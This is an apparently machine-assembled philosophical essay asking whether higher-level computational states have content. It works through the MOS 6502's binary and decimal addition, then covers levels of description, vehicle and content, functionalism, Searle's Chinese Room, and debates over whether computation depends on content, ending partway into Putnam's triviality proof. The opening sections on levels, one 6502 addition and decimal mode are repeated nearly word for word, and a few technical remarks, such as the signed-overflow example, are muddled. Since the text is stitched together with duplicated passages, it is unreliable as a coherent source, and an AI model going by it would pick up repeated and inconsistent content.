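# Whether higher-level computational states can have representational content, as software is distinguished from the chip that runs it

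## Levels of description in a computer, and what it is for a state to represent something

Engineers describe the same computer as a few thousand transistors switching on and off, as a set of logic gates, as a processor working through a list of instructions, or as a program that keeps the score of a game. Each of these is a level of description, with its own vocabulary for the system's parts and states. All of them can be true of the same chip at the same moment. The transistor description includes only voltages and currents, while the program description includes a score, which is about how many points a player has.

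Philosophers, neuroscientists and, more recently, AI researchers have used this arrangement as a model for minds. In this model, neurons are something like transistors, and beliefs or perceptions are something like the states of a program. Like program states, they are real states of the system that represent things, but they appear only in higher-level descriptions. Many researchers now describe artificial neural networks in a similar way. Whether the model is good depends partly on what is true of ordinary computers, which is easiest to check on an old, small and thoroughly documented chip.

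### One addition in the MOS 6502

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor from 1975. It, or a near-identical version, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried out the methods of neuroscience on the chip, in which they counted 3,510 switching transistors. Suppose a game is running on this chip and the player has just hit a target worth five points.

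The lowest level of description is in terms of voltages. *Latches inside* (2020), an account of the Intel 8086, a processor that used the same kind of transistor, treats the transistor as a switch. Voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two other terminals, and 0 volts blocks it. An inverter is a circuit in which the output wire is connected to ground through one such switch and to the power supply through a resistor. When the input is low, the switch is off and the resistor pulls the wire high; when the input is high, the switch conducts and the wire drops low. *NMOS Depletion Mode Transistors*, a page on VisualChips, a wiki about reverse-engineered chips including the 6502, explains that other logic gates also use a network of pull-down transistors under a single pull-up. Two switches in series make a NAND gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are high.

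From this level up, engineers mostly stop mentioning volts and write 1 for high and 0 for low. Two inverters that feed each other stay in whichever state they are in, so together they store one bit. *Visual circuit tutorial* shows such a pair on a related Nintendo chip. Eight one-bit stores make a one-byte register. A few gates make a one-bit adder, which takes two bits and a carry and outputs a sum and a new carry. A row of these adders can add whole bytes.

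Suppose the accumulator, the register in which the 6502 does its arithmetic, holds 00100101, and the byte to add is 00000101. The rightmost column is 1 + 1, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The next column is 0 + 0 plus the carry, which leaves 1. The third column is 1 + 1, which leaves 0 and carries 1 into the fourth column, where the 0 becomes 1. The other columns don't change, so the accumulator ends up holding 00101010. Read as ordinary binary numbers, its contents have gone from 37 to 42.

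All of this is one instruction, ADC, for "add with carry". The *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual*, whose second edition MOS Technology issued in January 1976, writes it as A + M + C → A. This means that the processor adds a value from memory and the carry left over from the previous operation to the accumulator, then puts the result back in the accumulator. A programmer can use the instruction from this description without knowing anything about gates.

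The line contains no mention of a score either. The score appears one level up, where the programmer has set aside a memory location, named it SCORE, and written a short routine that clears the carry flag, loads SCORE into the accumulator, adds 5, and stores the result in SCORE. At this level, the event is an increase of five in the player's score.

### The same byte in decimal mode

On the 6502, the number a byte represents, and therefore the score, depends on a flag in the processor as well as on the byte's bits. An instruction called SED sets this one-bit flag, and while it is on, the chip adds in decimal. Each four-bit half of the byte then stands for one decimal digit, a format called binary-coded decimal. In the manual's example, 79 + 14, the bytes 0111 1001 and 0001 0100 go in and 1001 0011 comes out, which is 93 in this format.

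Here is the earlier addition in both modes.

| Mode | Byte in the accumulator | Byte added | Resulting byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 00100101 (37) | 00000101 (5) | 00101010 (42) |
| Decimal | 00100101 (25) | 00000101 (5) | 00110000 (30) |

The adder that takes 25 to 30 works as two four-bit halves with a decimal correction, according to VisualChips' *6502DecimalMode*. The right halves, 0101 and 0101, sum to 1010, which is ten and so not a decimal digit. The correction turns this into 0000 and sends a carry to the left half, where 0010 becomes 0011. The two halves now read 3 and 0.

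Butterfield (1984) notes in *Decimal Mode*, a column for home programmers, that many games kept their scores in decimal mode, because a game only adds points to a score and displays it, and decimal digits are easier to display.

Turning the flag on doesn't change any voltage in the accumulator. The same eight voltages that stood for 37 now stand for 25, so the accumulator's voltages alone don't determine what the byte stands for.

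I don't think the physical states of the register and the flag together are enough to settle what a byte represents. The flag affects only addition and subtraction, and the chip does other things with bytes. To put a score of 30 on the screen, Butterfield's routine splits the byte into its two digits and turns each into a character code by setting two further bits. The code for the character "0" is 00110000, the same byte that stood for a score of 30 a moment earlier. The flag's setting has nothing to do with this difference in what the byte represents.

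## Levels of description in a computer, and what it is for a state to represent something

Engineers can describe the same computer as a few thousand transistors switching on and off, a set of logic gates, a processor working through a list of instructions, or a program that keeps the score of a game. Each of these is a level of description, with its own vocabulary for the system's parts and states. All of these descriptions can be true of the same chip at the same moment. A description of the transistors includes only voltages and currents, while a description of the program includes a score, and a score is about something, namely how many points a player has.

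Philosophers, neuroscientists and, more recently, people who study artificial intelligence have used this arrangement as a model for minds. In this model, neurons are something like transistors, and beliefs or perceptions are something like the states of a program, in that they are real states of the system that represent things but appear only in a higher-level description. Some researchers describe artificial neural networks in a similar way. Whether the model is a good one depends partly on what is true of ordinary computers, and the easiest way to find out is to study an old, small and thoroughly documented chip.

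### One addition in the MOS 6502

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor from 1975. It or a near-identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on this chip, and they counted 3,510 switching transistors in it. Suppose a game is running on the chip and the player has just hit a target worth five points.

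The lowest level of description is voltages. *Latches inside* (2020), an account of the Intel 8086, which used the same kind of transistor as the 6502, treats the transistor as a switch. Voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between the other two, and 0 volts on the gate blocks it. An inverter consists of one such switch between a wire and ground, with a resistor connecting the wire to the power supply. When the input to the gate is low, the switch is off and the resistor pulls the wire high. When the input is high, the switch conducts and the wire drops low. *NMOS Depletion Mode Transistors*, a page on VisualChips, a wiki about reverse-engineered chips including the 6502, explains that other logic gates are also built from a network of pull-down transistors under a single pull-up. Two switches in series make a NAND gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are high.

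From here on, engineers mostly write 1 for high voltage and 0 for low. Two inverters that feed each other stay in whichever state they are in, so together they store one bit. *Visual circuit tutorial* shows such a pair on a related Nintendo chip. Eight one-bit stores make a one-byte register. A few gates make a one-bit adder, which takes two bits and a carry and outputs a sum and a new carry. A row of these adders can add whole bytes.

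Suppose the accumulator, the register in which the 6502 does its arithmetic, holds 00100101, and the byte to add is 00000101. In the rightmost column, 1 + 1 leaves 0 and carries 1. In the next, 0 + 0 plus the carry leaves 1. In the third, 1 + 1 leaves 0 and carries 1 into the fourth, which becomes 1. The other columns don't change, so the accumulator ends up holding 00101010. In ordinary binary notation, it has gone from 37 to 42.

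All of this is one instruction, ADC, for "add with carry". The *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual* (MOS Technology, second edition, January 1976) gives it as A + M + C → A, which means that the processor adds a value from memory and the carry from the previous operation to the accumulator, then stores the result in the accumulator. A programmer can use the instruction from this description without knowing anything about gates.

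The score first appears one level up from that line, where the programmer has reserved a location in memory, named it SCORE, and written a short routine that clears the carry, loads SCORE into the accumulator, adds 5, and stores the result in SCORE. At this level, the event is that the player's score went up by five.

### The same byte in decimal mode

On the 6502, the number a byte stands for, and therefore the score, can depend on a processor setting as well as on the byte's bits. An instruction called SED sets a one-bit flag inside the processor, and while that flag is on, the chip adds in decimal. Each four-bit half of the byte then stands for one decimal digit, a format called binary-coded decimal. In the manual's example, 79 + 14, the chip adds the bytes 0111 1001 and 0001 0100 and produces 1001 0011, which is 93 in this format.

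Here is the earlier addition in both modes.

| Mode | Byte in the accumulator | Byte added | Resulting byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 00100101 (37) | 00000101 (5) | 00101010 (42) |
| Decimal | 00100101 (25) | 00000101 (5) | 00110000 (30) |

The adder can add 5 to 25 and get 30 because it works as two four-bit halves with a decimal correction, according to VisualChips' *6502DecimalMode*. The right halves, 0101 and 0101, sum to 1010, or ten, which is too large for one decimal digit. The correction changes this to 0000 and carries 1 to the left half, which goes from 0010 to 0011, so the two halves now read as 3 and 0.

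Programmers used decimal mode for the job in the example. Butterfield (1984), in *Decimal Mode*, a magazine column on machine language, remarks that many games kept their scores in decimal because a game only adds to the score and displays it, and decimal digits are easy to display.

Turning the flag on doesn't change any voltage in the accumulator. The same eight voltages that stood for 37 now stand for 25, so the voltages in the register alone don't determine what the byte represents.

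Even together with the flag, which is also a physical state, the register does not determine what its byte represents. The flag affects only addition and subtraction, and the chip does other things with bytes. To put a score of 30 on the screen, Butterfield's routine splits the byte into its two digits and turns each digit into a character code. The code for the character "0" is 00110000, the same byte that stood for a score of 30 a moment earlier, and the flag does not account for the difference in meaning.

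Negative numbers raise the same problem in a purer form. Add 2 to 127 in binary mode and the accumulator holds 10000001. A program that uses only positive numbers should read this as 129, while a program that reserves the leftmost bit for a minus sign should read it as −127, which is wrong. The chip also sets a separate overflow flag, which the second program can check. The adder does the same thing and sets the same flags in both cases. According to the manual, signed arithmetic requires no change to the adder, only a different interpretation of the results.

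The decimal flag's meaning also depends on the rest of the chip. Nintendo's home console used a version of the 6502 without five of the transistors that make the decimal correction. On that chip, VisualChips reports, the flag still turns on and off correctly, but sums stay binary. Adding 5 to a decimal 25 there gives 0010 1010. The right half, 1010, isn't a decimal digit, so Butterfield's display routine would print the result as "2:".

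So if something in the machine fixes what the byte stands for, it would have to be something wider than the byte plus a flag, such as what the rest of the program does with the byte. Or perhaps the programmer fixes it, and nothing in the machine does.

### Three things people call levels

The word "level" covers more than one relation. In *Levels*, the philosopher Craver warns that the metaphor means different things in different contexts and that people can easily slide between those meanings. He suggests asking what kinds of things are at the levels, how one level relates to the next, and what determines an item's level. These questions distinguish three uses of the word that matter for computers and brains.

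One use of "level" concerns parts and wholes. Transistors are parts of gates, gates are parts of the adder, and the adder is part of the chip. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) call these levels of organisation. The whole and what it does are at a higher level than the parts and what they do. A brain has levels in this sense too. Jonas and Kording match the chip's hierarchy to the brain's regions, circuits, microcircuits, neurons and synapses.

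Layers of software are related differently, by implementation, which is the relation between a computation and the physical or lower-level system that carries it out. The hardware implements the score, but the score is not a larger object made of registers. It is in a memory location at one moment and in the accumulator the next, and a score too big for one byte takes up several. Layers can be added without making the machine any bigger. Steve Wozniak wrote a program for the Apple II, SWEET16, that made the eight-bit 6502 behave like a processor with sixteen registers of sixteen bits each. Programs for SWEET16 load and add values in those registers. Inspecting the chip would not reveal these registers, because they exist only in the way the eight-bit machine runs Wozniak's program.

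The neuroscientist David Marr meant a third thing by "levels": three questions about any system that processes information. They are what it computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and what it is made of. His example was a cash register. It adds, and addition is the right operation because prices combine by the rules of addition (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the items doesn't change the bill). Its procedure might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry, and its material might be metal wheels or transistors. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr lists four levels instead of three, with a separate one for the particular mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed.

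Marr's questions apply to the game score. The program computes a sum because points accumulate. Its procedure may use binary or binary-coded decimal. Adding 5 points to a score of 25 changes the stored bits from 00100101 to 00110000 in decimal, and from 00011001 to 00011110 in binary. The representations and steps differ, but the program computes the same sum. In both cases the physical material is silicon.

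Bechtel and Shagrir stress that Marr's levels are not levels of parts and wholes. All three of his questions can be asked about a whole chip, and also about a single one-bit adder inside it. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on the Brains blog, accuses Marr of "two-levelism", Bill Lycan's name for the view that explanations of the mind come in two levels, the cognitive or algorithmic one and the neural one. According to the post, adding a computational level does not answer the charge, because brains and computers both have a great many levels of mechanism. Whatever Marr himself held, his three questions can be asked about mechanisms of any size. For the comparison between minds and software, the most important sense of "level" is the one about layers and implementation. The phrase "higher level" doesn't specify which sense is meant, so an argument that starts with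 wholes and parts can end with a conclusion about programs that it doesn't support.

Implementation also allows multiple realisation, meaning that one program can run on many kinds of hardware. The same standard procedure for never losing at noughts and crosses has run on electronic computers and on a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. A modern computer can also stand in for the whole 6502 processor. The team that photographed and traced the chip wrote a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire and runs the old games.

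Whether two systems count as running the same program depends on the level of description. The binary and decimal versions of the score routine both realise "add five points", but they realise different sequences of bytes. Physical similarity is a poor guide to whether a machine realises a given routine. Nintendo's chip is physically almost a copy of the 6502 but does not realise the decimal routine, while a simulator does so on a computer with no physical resemblance to the 6502.

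### Vehicle and content

Philosophers call the state or structure in a system that does the representing the vehicle, which here is the state of a memory location. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as that the player has 25 points. Because it has content, the vehicle can be correct or incorrect. The two are easy to confuse because programmers use one name, SCORE, for both, but only the vehicle has a voltage and a place on a circuit board.

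The possibility of error is the most useful mark of content. A vehicle misrepresents when it represents something as being so and it is not. If a programmer forgets to clear the carry before adding five points to a score of 25, and the last operation left a carry of 1, the accumulator goes to 31, though the player has earned 30. The transistors all switched normally, and the ADC instruction followed its rule, since A + M + C is 31. The result is wrong only as a score, measured against what the player has done in the game. A theory of how states represent things is therefore incomplete unless it also explains what would make a state wrong.

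The byte in the example stands for a number, and the number stands for a quantity of points. Decimal mode raises a doubt about the first step, and a different doubt applies to the second. Two identical chips could run the same routine, one wired to a game and the other to a car park counter that adds five visitors for each minibus that arrives. The voltages, instructions and numbers would all match, but one byte would be about points and the other about people. If that description is right, even the complete state of the chip doesn't determine what the byte is about, which depends partly on the chip's surroundings or on what someone uses it for.

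The obvious explanation in this case is that a programmer chose to keep points in that location and players read the screen accordingly. Such content is called derived, because a state has it only if someone designed the state or interprets it that way. Ink on a page also has derived content. Original content does not depend on anyone's interpretation, and human thoughts are the usual candidate for having it. The reason for believing in original content is that there would otherwise be a regress. If the score means something because a programmer thinks of it as a score, her thought must have content too, and if that thought needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thought would need another, and so on without end. Some philosophers reply that the distinction is a mistake and that thoughts get their content in much the same way as the score does.

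The distinction matters for the model because the brain, unlike the chip, has no manual. A chip's designers settle on its registers and instructions before it is built, and anyone unsure what a flag is for can look it up. If the content of software is all derived, the model shows how a physical system can have higher-level states but does not explain how a brain's states could mean anything without a programmer. Theories on which content comes from a state's role, history or surroundings are attempts to explain this without appealing to an interpreter.

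### Neural networks are already software

An artificial neural network is a large calculation, loosely inspired by nerve cells, made up of units that each hold a number called an activation. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture or a numerical code for a piece of text, and the last layer holds the output. Each unit after the first layer multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if two units have activations 1 and 2, and the weights from them to a third unit are 0.5 and −0.1, the total is 0.3, and the third unit's activation is 0.3. A training procedure sets the weights by starting with arbitrary ones and adjusting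 them slightly over many examples, so that the outputs come closer to the desired ones. A language model is a network trained in this way to predict how a text continues.

The units of such a network are numbers that a program stores, just as SCORE is, and not pieces of hardware like transistors. The program runs on chips with registers and adders. Transistors make up gates, gates carry out instructions, and instructions make up a program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. The units and their activations appear only at the level of that program. The first content they have is of the familiar derived kind, in that a pattern of bits stands for 0.3 because engineers agreed on a format for fractions.

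The claim that a language model represents the position on a chessboard, or whether a sentence is true, concerns a level above the units. It holds that some pattern across many activations is a vehicle with content that no engineer gave it. In this respect, trained networks fall between the chip and the brain. People designed every level up to the units and can state exactly what each one does. Above the units, they have only the weights that training produced, with no description of what the patterns do. But people did choose the training examples and the goal, so one could still argue that any content at this higher level is derived, though indirectly.

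Whether a state exists at such a higher level is a separate question from whether it means anything and, if so, what makes it mean that. The first question is easy to check for the game. If someone writes the byte 01100000 into SCORE halfway through play, the screen shows 60, and if the player then hits another five-point target, it shows 65. The score is a state that one can change, with the effects one would expect from a description of the game. The car-park counter would pass the same test, byte for byte, but its 65 would be about people, so the test does not settle what the state means.

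## The argument that the mind is to the brain as software is to hardware

Cognitive scientists often say that the mind is the software of the brain. The slogan came from a theory of what mental states are, and it is appealing partly because it seems to explain how a physical thing could have states that are about something, as a game's score is about points.

### Putnam, Newell and Block

The philosopher Hilary Putnam began in 1960 with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of states. A table lists what it does for each combination of state and symbol, and which state comes next. Suppose such a machine has two states, A and B, and reads a row of 1s that ends in a blank. Whenever it reads a 1, it switches to the other state. At the blank, it prints "even" if it is in A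 and "odd" if it is in B. If it starts in A, it correctly reports whether the number of 1s was even. Being in state A consists entirely of these connections to inputs, outputs and the other state, so the machine could be made of brass or silicon.

Putnam suggested that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, a view philosophers call functionalism. Pain, for instance, might be whatever state is normally caused by injury and in turn causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. According to Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Putnam held back in 1960 from saying that mental states are Turing machine states, because outside causes might interfere with the mind in ways that no machine table covers. By 1967 he had concluded that they are states of a Turing machine whose transitions have probabilities. Piccinini suspects that one of Putnam's reasons was a belief that everything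 is such a machine under some description. If so, the conclusion reveals little about minds, since it would be equally true of everything else.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in *The Knowledge Level* (1981) that computer systems have a further level immediately above the program, or "symbol", level. At this knowledge level, one describes a system by its goals and what it knows, and predicts that it will do whatever its knowledge indicates will achieve those goals. For example, someone can predict that a good chess program will take an undefended queen without knowing how it stores the board. Newell thought these levels were features of the physical world, not just convenient ways of looking at it.

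How a system stores its knowledge still matters a great deal at the symbol level. Newell discusses the puzzle of whether dominoes, each covering two squares, can exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A program that stores the problem as possible arrangements of dominoes faces an impractically large search, while one that stores only the number of squares of each colour can answer almost immediately. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. The dominoes cannot cover the board because each one covers a square of each colour.

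Newell also wrote that a data structure represents something because all the procedures that process it transform it in ways that fit an interpretation of it. For SCORE, these would include the routine that adds five when the player hits a target and the routine that prints the digits. On this account, what a stored byte represents depends on the rest of the program.

*The Mind as the Software of the Brain* explains how a program can account for an intelligent capacity. A machine can multiply *m* by *n* by starting from zero and adding *m* to it *n* times. To do this, it needs only to add, subtract 1 and check whether a register has reached zero. These operations can be broken down further into components such as logic gates, whose workings electronics explains. The hope is to explain human intelligence in the same way, by breaking intelligent capacities into less intelligent ones until only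 mechanical ones remain. It doesn't matter what the components are made of. Block illustrates this with an AND gate made of a cat and three mice, in which the cat strains hard enough to let the third mouse reach its cheese only if the cat can see the other two.

Block separates intelligence from aboutness, and this kind of breakdown explains only intelligence. In his description of the multiplier, the registers hold representations of *m* and *n* from the first step. He explains how the machine gets from those numbers to their product, but he assumes that the registers represent numbers.

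### From a program to content

Neither Newell nor Block sets out the inference from "the brain has a program level" to "that level has content" as a formal argument. It would go something like this:

1. The brain runs a program.
2. Some states of a running program have content, as a game's score does.
3. They have that content because of the part they play in the program.
4. Some states of the brain's program play parts of that kind.
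5. So those states of the brain have content, and would have it even if nobody interpreted them.

Piccinini notes that people have long found computational theories of mind attractive because computers and minds both seem to work with things that have meaning. He doesn't think this firmly supports the comparison, because philosophers agree so little about where mental content comes from.

Most of the argument's problems are with premise 3. Without it, one could accept the first two premises and still think that a score's content is entirely derived. The car-park counter is a problem for this premise because it runs the same routine as the game, but its byte is about people. A defender could weaken the premise to say that the program fixes which number the byte stands for, while something else fixes what the number counts.

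### What it takes to run a program

Premise 1 is ambiguous. According to Piccinini, most philosophers have assumed that a system runs a program if a description of the program maps onto a physical description of the system. He objects that this turns everything into a computer. For example, some cosmologists model galaxies with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Such a model may describe a galaxy well, but the galaxy isn't running the cosmologists' software. Models with different time steps or cell sizes would describe it too, so on this assumption the galaxy would be running all of them at once.

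In engineering, software consists of strings of digits that a machine stores in memory and that determine which operations its processor performs. On the 6502 processor, the instruction to add the next byte is itself a byte, 01101001. Flipping the leftmost bit turns it into the instruction to subtract. In a video game that uses this instruction to add points, a player who hits a five-point target then loses six points, because the routine clears the carry first and subtraction with a cleared carry takes away one more. So the program is a physical part of the machine as well as a description of what the machine does.

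Many devices compute without storing a program. Block describes an adder for two one-bit numbers made of two gates. One outputs 1 when its inputs differ, which gives the right-hand digit of the sum, and the other outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which gives the carry. The circuit adds, but it contains no list of instructions. Piccinini puts many calculators and many neural networks in this class. Although a network runs as part of a stored program, the patterns that training produces in it are not instructions that a processor fetches and executes.

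Piccinini argues that if the brain literally had software, the mind would be a stable state of one of the brain's components. It would persist during deep sleep, as programs remain in a computer that is switched off. The hypothesis would also explain why people can learn so many different tasks, since a computer gains new abilities when it gets new programs. Whether brains have anything like a program store and a processor is a question for neuroscience.

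But even literal software need not have content. Piccinini points out that some automatic looms execute programs whether or not the digits they use mean anything. Finding a stored program in the brain would therefore be excellent evidence for premise 1 but no evidence for premise 3.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known argument opposes the idea that playing a part in a program is enough to give a state content. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the rule book and passes out the characters it prescribes, and the rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. He has done everything a computer would do to run the same program, but he doesn't understand a word of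 Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by running the program either.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle gives the reasoning in a shorter form. Programs are purely formal rules for handling symbols by their shape, or syntax. Minds have contents, or semantics. Syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, so running a program isn't sufficient for having a mind.

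The usual response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book, characters and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

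This answer works only if the man must understand whatever a system inside him understands, and the layers of software in a computer give a reason to doubt that. Wozniak's SWEET16 program provides sixteen-bit registers, although the 6502 that runs it has an eight-bit accumulator. If facts about the 6502 don't carry over to the machine it imitates, the man's ignorance of Chinese might not carry over to the system he implements. The systems reply blocks the inference from the man's ignorance to the system's, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

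Searle's general premise is that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, which he regards as a simple logical truth. Hardly anyone would disagree if "syntax" means the shapes of individual symbols. But if it means the entire network of causes and effects among a program's states, Newell's account of representation comes close to contradicting the premise, so Searle needs an argument for it.

Some critics accept that shuffling characters in a sealed room could never make one of them mean "hamburger". They would add cameras and limbs so that the system could find and pick up hamburgers. That may well be an improvement, but it means giving up premise 3, because part of the content would come from connections outside the program.

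### Whether anything is a symbol without an observer

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. About ten years later, he decided that he shouldn't have granted even this, because "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Physics describes masses, charges and voltages, and a voltage is a 1 or a 0 only if someone treats it that way.

Searle supports his argument by quoting Block, who says that engineers assign 1 to a voltage by convention. He contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor is a device that produces a certain physical effect, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. A computer, on the usual definition, is anything to which one can assign 0s and 1s in the right way, so cats, pigeons and water pipes could all serve as computers. Searle also compares computers with chairs. A natural object might have the shape of a chair, but it functions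 as a chair only for people who use it as one.

Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an old word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program. He allows that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations among the states, could rule this out. But he thinks the deeper problem would remain, because someone would still have to assign the symbols.

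On this view, Block's method of breaking capacities down into simpler ones still leaves a need for an interpreter. It ends with gates that handle 0s and 1s, and those need an interpreter as much as the multiplication did. The user interprets an ordinary computer, but the brain has no user. Searle concludes that programs can't explain how the brain works. Describing a nail as computing how far to travel into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood wouldn't explain anything about nails.

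I think this objection is weaker against the existence of a program level than against its having content. Searle admits that one could find a pattern of events in his brain that matched a program. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, agrees with Searle that calling something a computer is partly a matter of perspective, but points out that the descriptions people then give of it are still true or false.

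Searle also has to account for ordinary explanations such as "that key did this because the computer is running one text editor and not another". He says they are legitimate because they refer indirectly to what a programmer intended. But if a random fault flips the leftmost bit of the add instruction and the score starts going down instead of up, the stored instruction explains the change even though nobody intended it. In Searle's favor, nothing in the physics seems to make the higher voltage a 1.

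Daniel Dennett has attacked a different part of Searle's position, the assumption that human thoughts have original content while computers have only derived content. Suppose you want to be frozen until the twenty-fifth century, and you build a robot to protect your capsule and find power for it. The robot has to make plans you never foresaw. Searle would say that its states have only derived content, because you designed it for your own purposes. Dennett replies that people are in the same position, since natural selection designed human bodies to preserve genes. If content that comes from a design process isn't original, then human beings don't have original content either.

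One objection is that natural selection, unlike the robot's builder, has nothing in mind, so it is unclear what content it could pass on. Dennett agrees that selection has no thoughts, but he holds that one can still interpret its products in terms of what they are for. This fits his wider view that having content is a matter of being successfully interpretable.

Even if Dennett is right, his reply doesn't save the software argument. It treats brains and computers alike, but it says content comes from a history of design rather than from the program alone. Block says that, for the computational approach, evolution is no more relevant to the nature of the mind than a programmer's intentions are to the nature of a program. Someone who holds that view can't also use Dennett's reply to explain where content comes from.

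### One gate, two truth tables

Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, and its output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, takes this example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. The first three columns below give the voltages, and the last two show the two possible ways to translate them into 1s and 0s.

| Input a | Input b | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
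|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The last column is the truth table for OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same in both cases.

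Swapping the labels is also a problem for the idea that a program at least fixes which numbers its bytes stand for. In a one-bit adder that takes a carry, the sum is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. Both rules still hold if 0 and 1 are exchanged everywhere, so the circuit is an adder under either labelling. The voltages in the 6502's addition of 5 to 37 can therefore also be read as a different correct addition. With the labels swapped, the accumulator starts at 218, the byte to add is 250, and the cleared carry counts as 1. The total is 469, which the chip correctly gives as 213 in the accumulator plus an outgoing carry worth 256.

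Shagrir makes a similar point with an imaginary brain cell. The cell receives one signal when something brown is in view and another when a cow is, each between 0 and 100 millivolts. If both inputs are above 50, the output is above 50. If both are below 25, so is the output. Otherwise, the output is between 25 and 50. The cell is an AND gate if everything above 50 counts as a 1, and an OR gate if everything above 25 does. These two readings divide the voltages at different points, while the readings in Sprevak's example differ only in the labels.

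Shagrir says that the cell computes AND because its signals represent brown things and cows and its job is to detect brown cows. A black-dog detector with the same wiring would also compute AND, since the specific content doesn't matter. The gate's behaviour has to match a mathematical relation among the things it represents, in this case the overlap between two sets. So on his view, content helps determine which computation a system performs.

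If that is correct, premise 3 is circular. A state was supposed to get its content from its role in a computation, but identifying the computation already requires that content. Shagrir accepts that theories that derive content from computation become circular, and he suggests that content could come from another source, such as causal links to the environment.

### Identifying computations without content

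Piccinini answers that computations don't depend on content. Computer designers and mathematicians who study computation tell one computation from another without asking what the digits mean. A digit, in his sense, is a state that belongs to one of a finite number of types, which differ in how they affect the mechanism. For example, two voltages are the same digit if they affect the machine in the same way.

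This handles Shagrir's cell fairly well. Where to divide the voltages depends on how the next cell responds to them. If it responds to 30 millivolts as it does to 10, but differently to 60, the division is at 50. If it responds differently to all three, there are three digits, and the first cell is computing neither AND nor OR. An experimenter can find this out with electrodes, without knowing what the cells represent.

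Dewhurst accepts that the choice between AND and OR for Sprevak's gate is "completely indeterminate from the perspective of computation alone". In his view, the gate computes the pattern in the voltage columns, and calling it AND or OR adds an interpretation. He applies the same reasoning to whole machines. If a chess computer and a machine that predicts share prices had exactly the same internal structure, they would perform the same computation, and only people's use of them would make one about chess.

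Dewhurst's view has a problem. The first gate outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. A second gate might output 5 volts when at least one input is at 5 volts. Engineers who write 1 for 5 volts call the first gate AND and the second OR. But the second gate outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0 volts, so the two gates have the same abstract pattern once the voltages are left out. If Dewhurst includes the voltages, he can tell the gates apart, but then it is hard to explain how a machine made of marbles or mice could perform the same computation as an electrical one. The problem is partly solved when both gates are in one machine, because they treat the same two digits differently and swapping the labels doesn't remove that difference. It remains unclear, however, which gate is AND.

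So Piccinini and Dewhurst can avoid the circularity, but that doesn't help premise 3. If computations don't depend on content, the pattern that remains is compatible with both AND and OR, and in the adder with both 37 and 218, so the program can't determine which is right.

Dewhurst goes further, claiming that what a computer's states represent always depends on an observer, though he calls his case for this only the beginning of an argument. He adapts Dennett's example of a vending machine built for American quarters that also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size, shape and weight. Either coin switches on the same internal state. Which coin that state represents, he says, depends on things outside the machine, such as what country it is in and which coin it usually receives. That seems right, but the machine's location and the coins people put into it are not matters of opinion, so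 content could depend on facts outside a machine without depending on an observer.

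## Proofs about when a physical system runs a given program

Searle argues that if the wall behind him runs WordStar, then a big enough wall runs every program, including any program that the brain runs. The claim that the brain runs a program might then be true, but it wouldn't be interesting. Whether he is right depends on what a physical system has to do to run, or implement, a program. On the mapping view, which Piccinini rejects, the system's physical states only have to match the program's states in the right order. Putnam proved that this view makes implementation trivial. Philosophers then proposed stricter conditions, and in 2025 a group of machine learning researchers proved a similar result about neural networks under one of the strictest of them.

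### Putnam's proof

Putnam published the proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), after he had turned against the computational view of the mind that he had helped to start. The proof is about finite automata without inputs. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows each one. For example, an automaton might have three states, A, B and C, where A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to A. If it starts in A and spends one minute in each state, it goes through A, B, C, A, B, C in six minutes.

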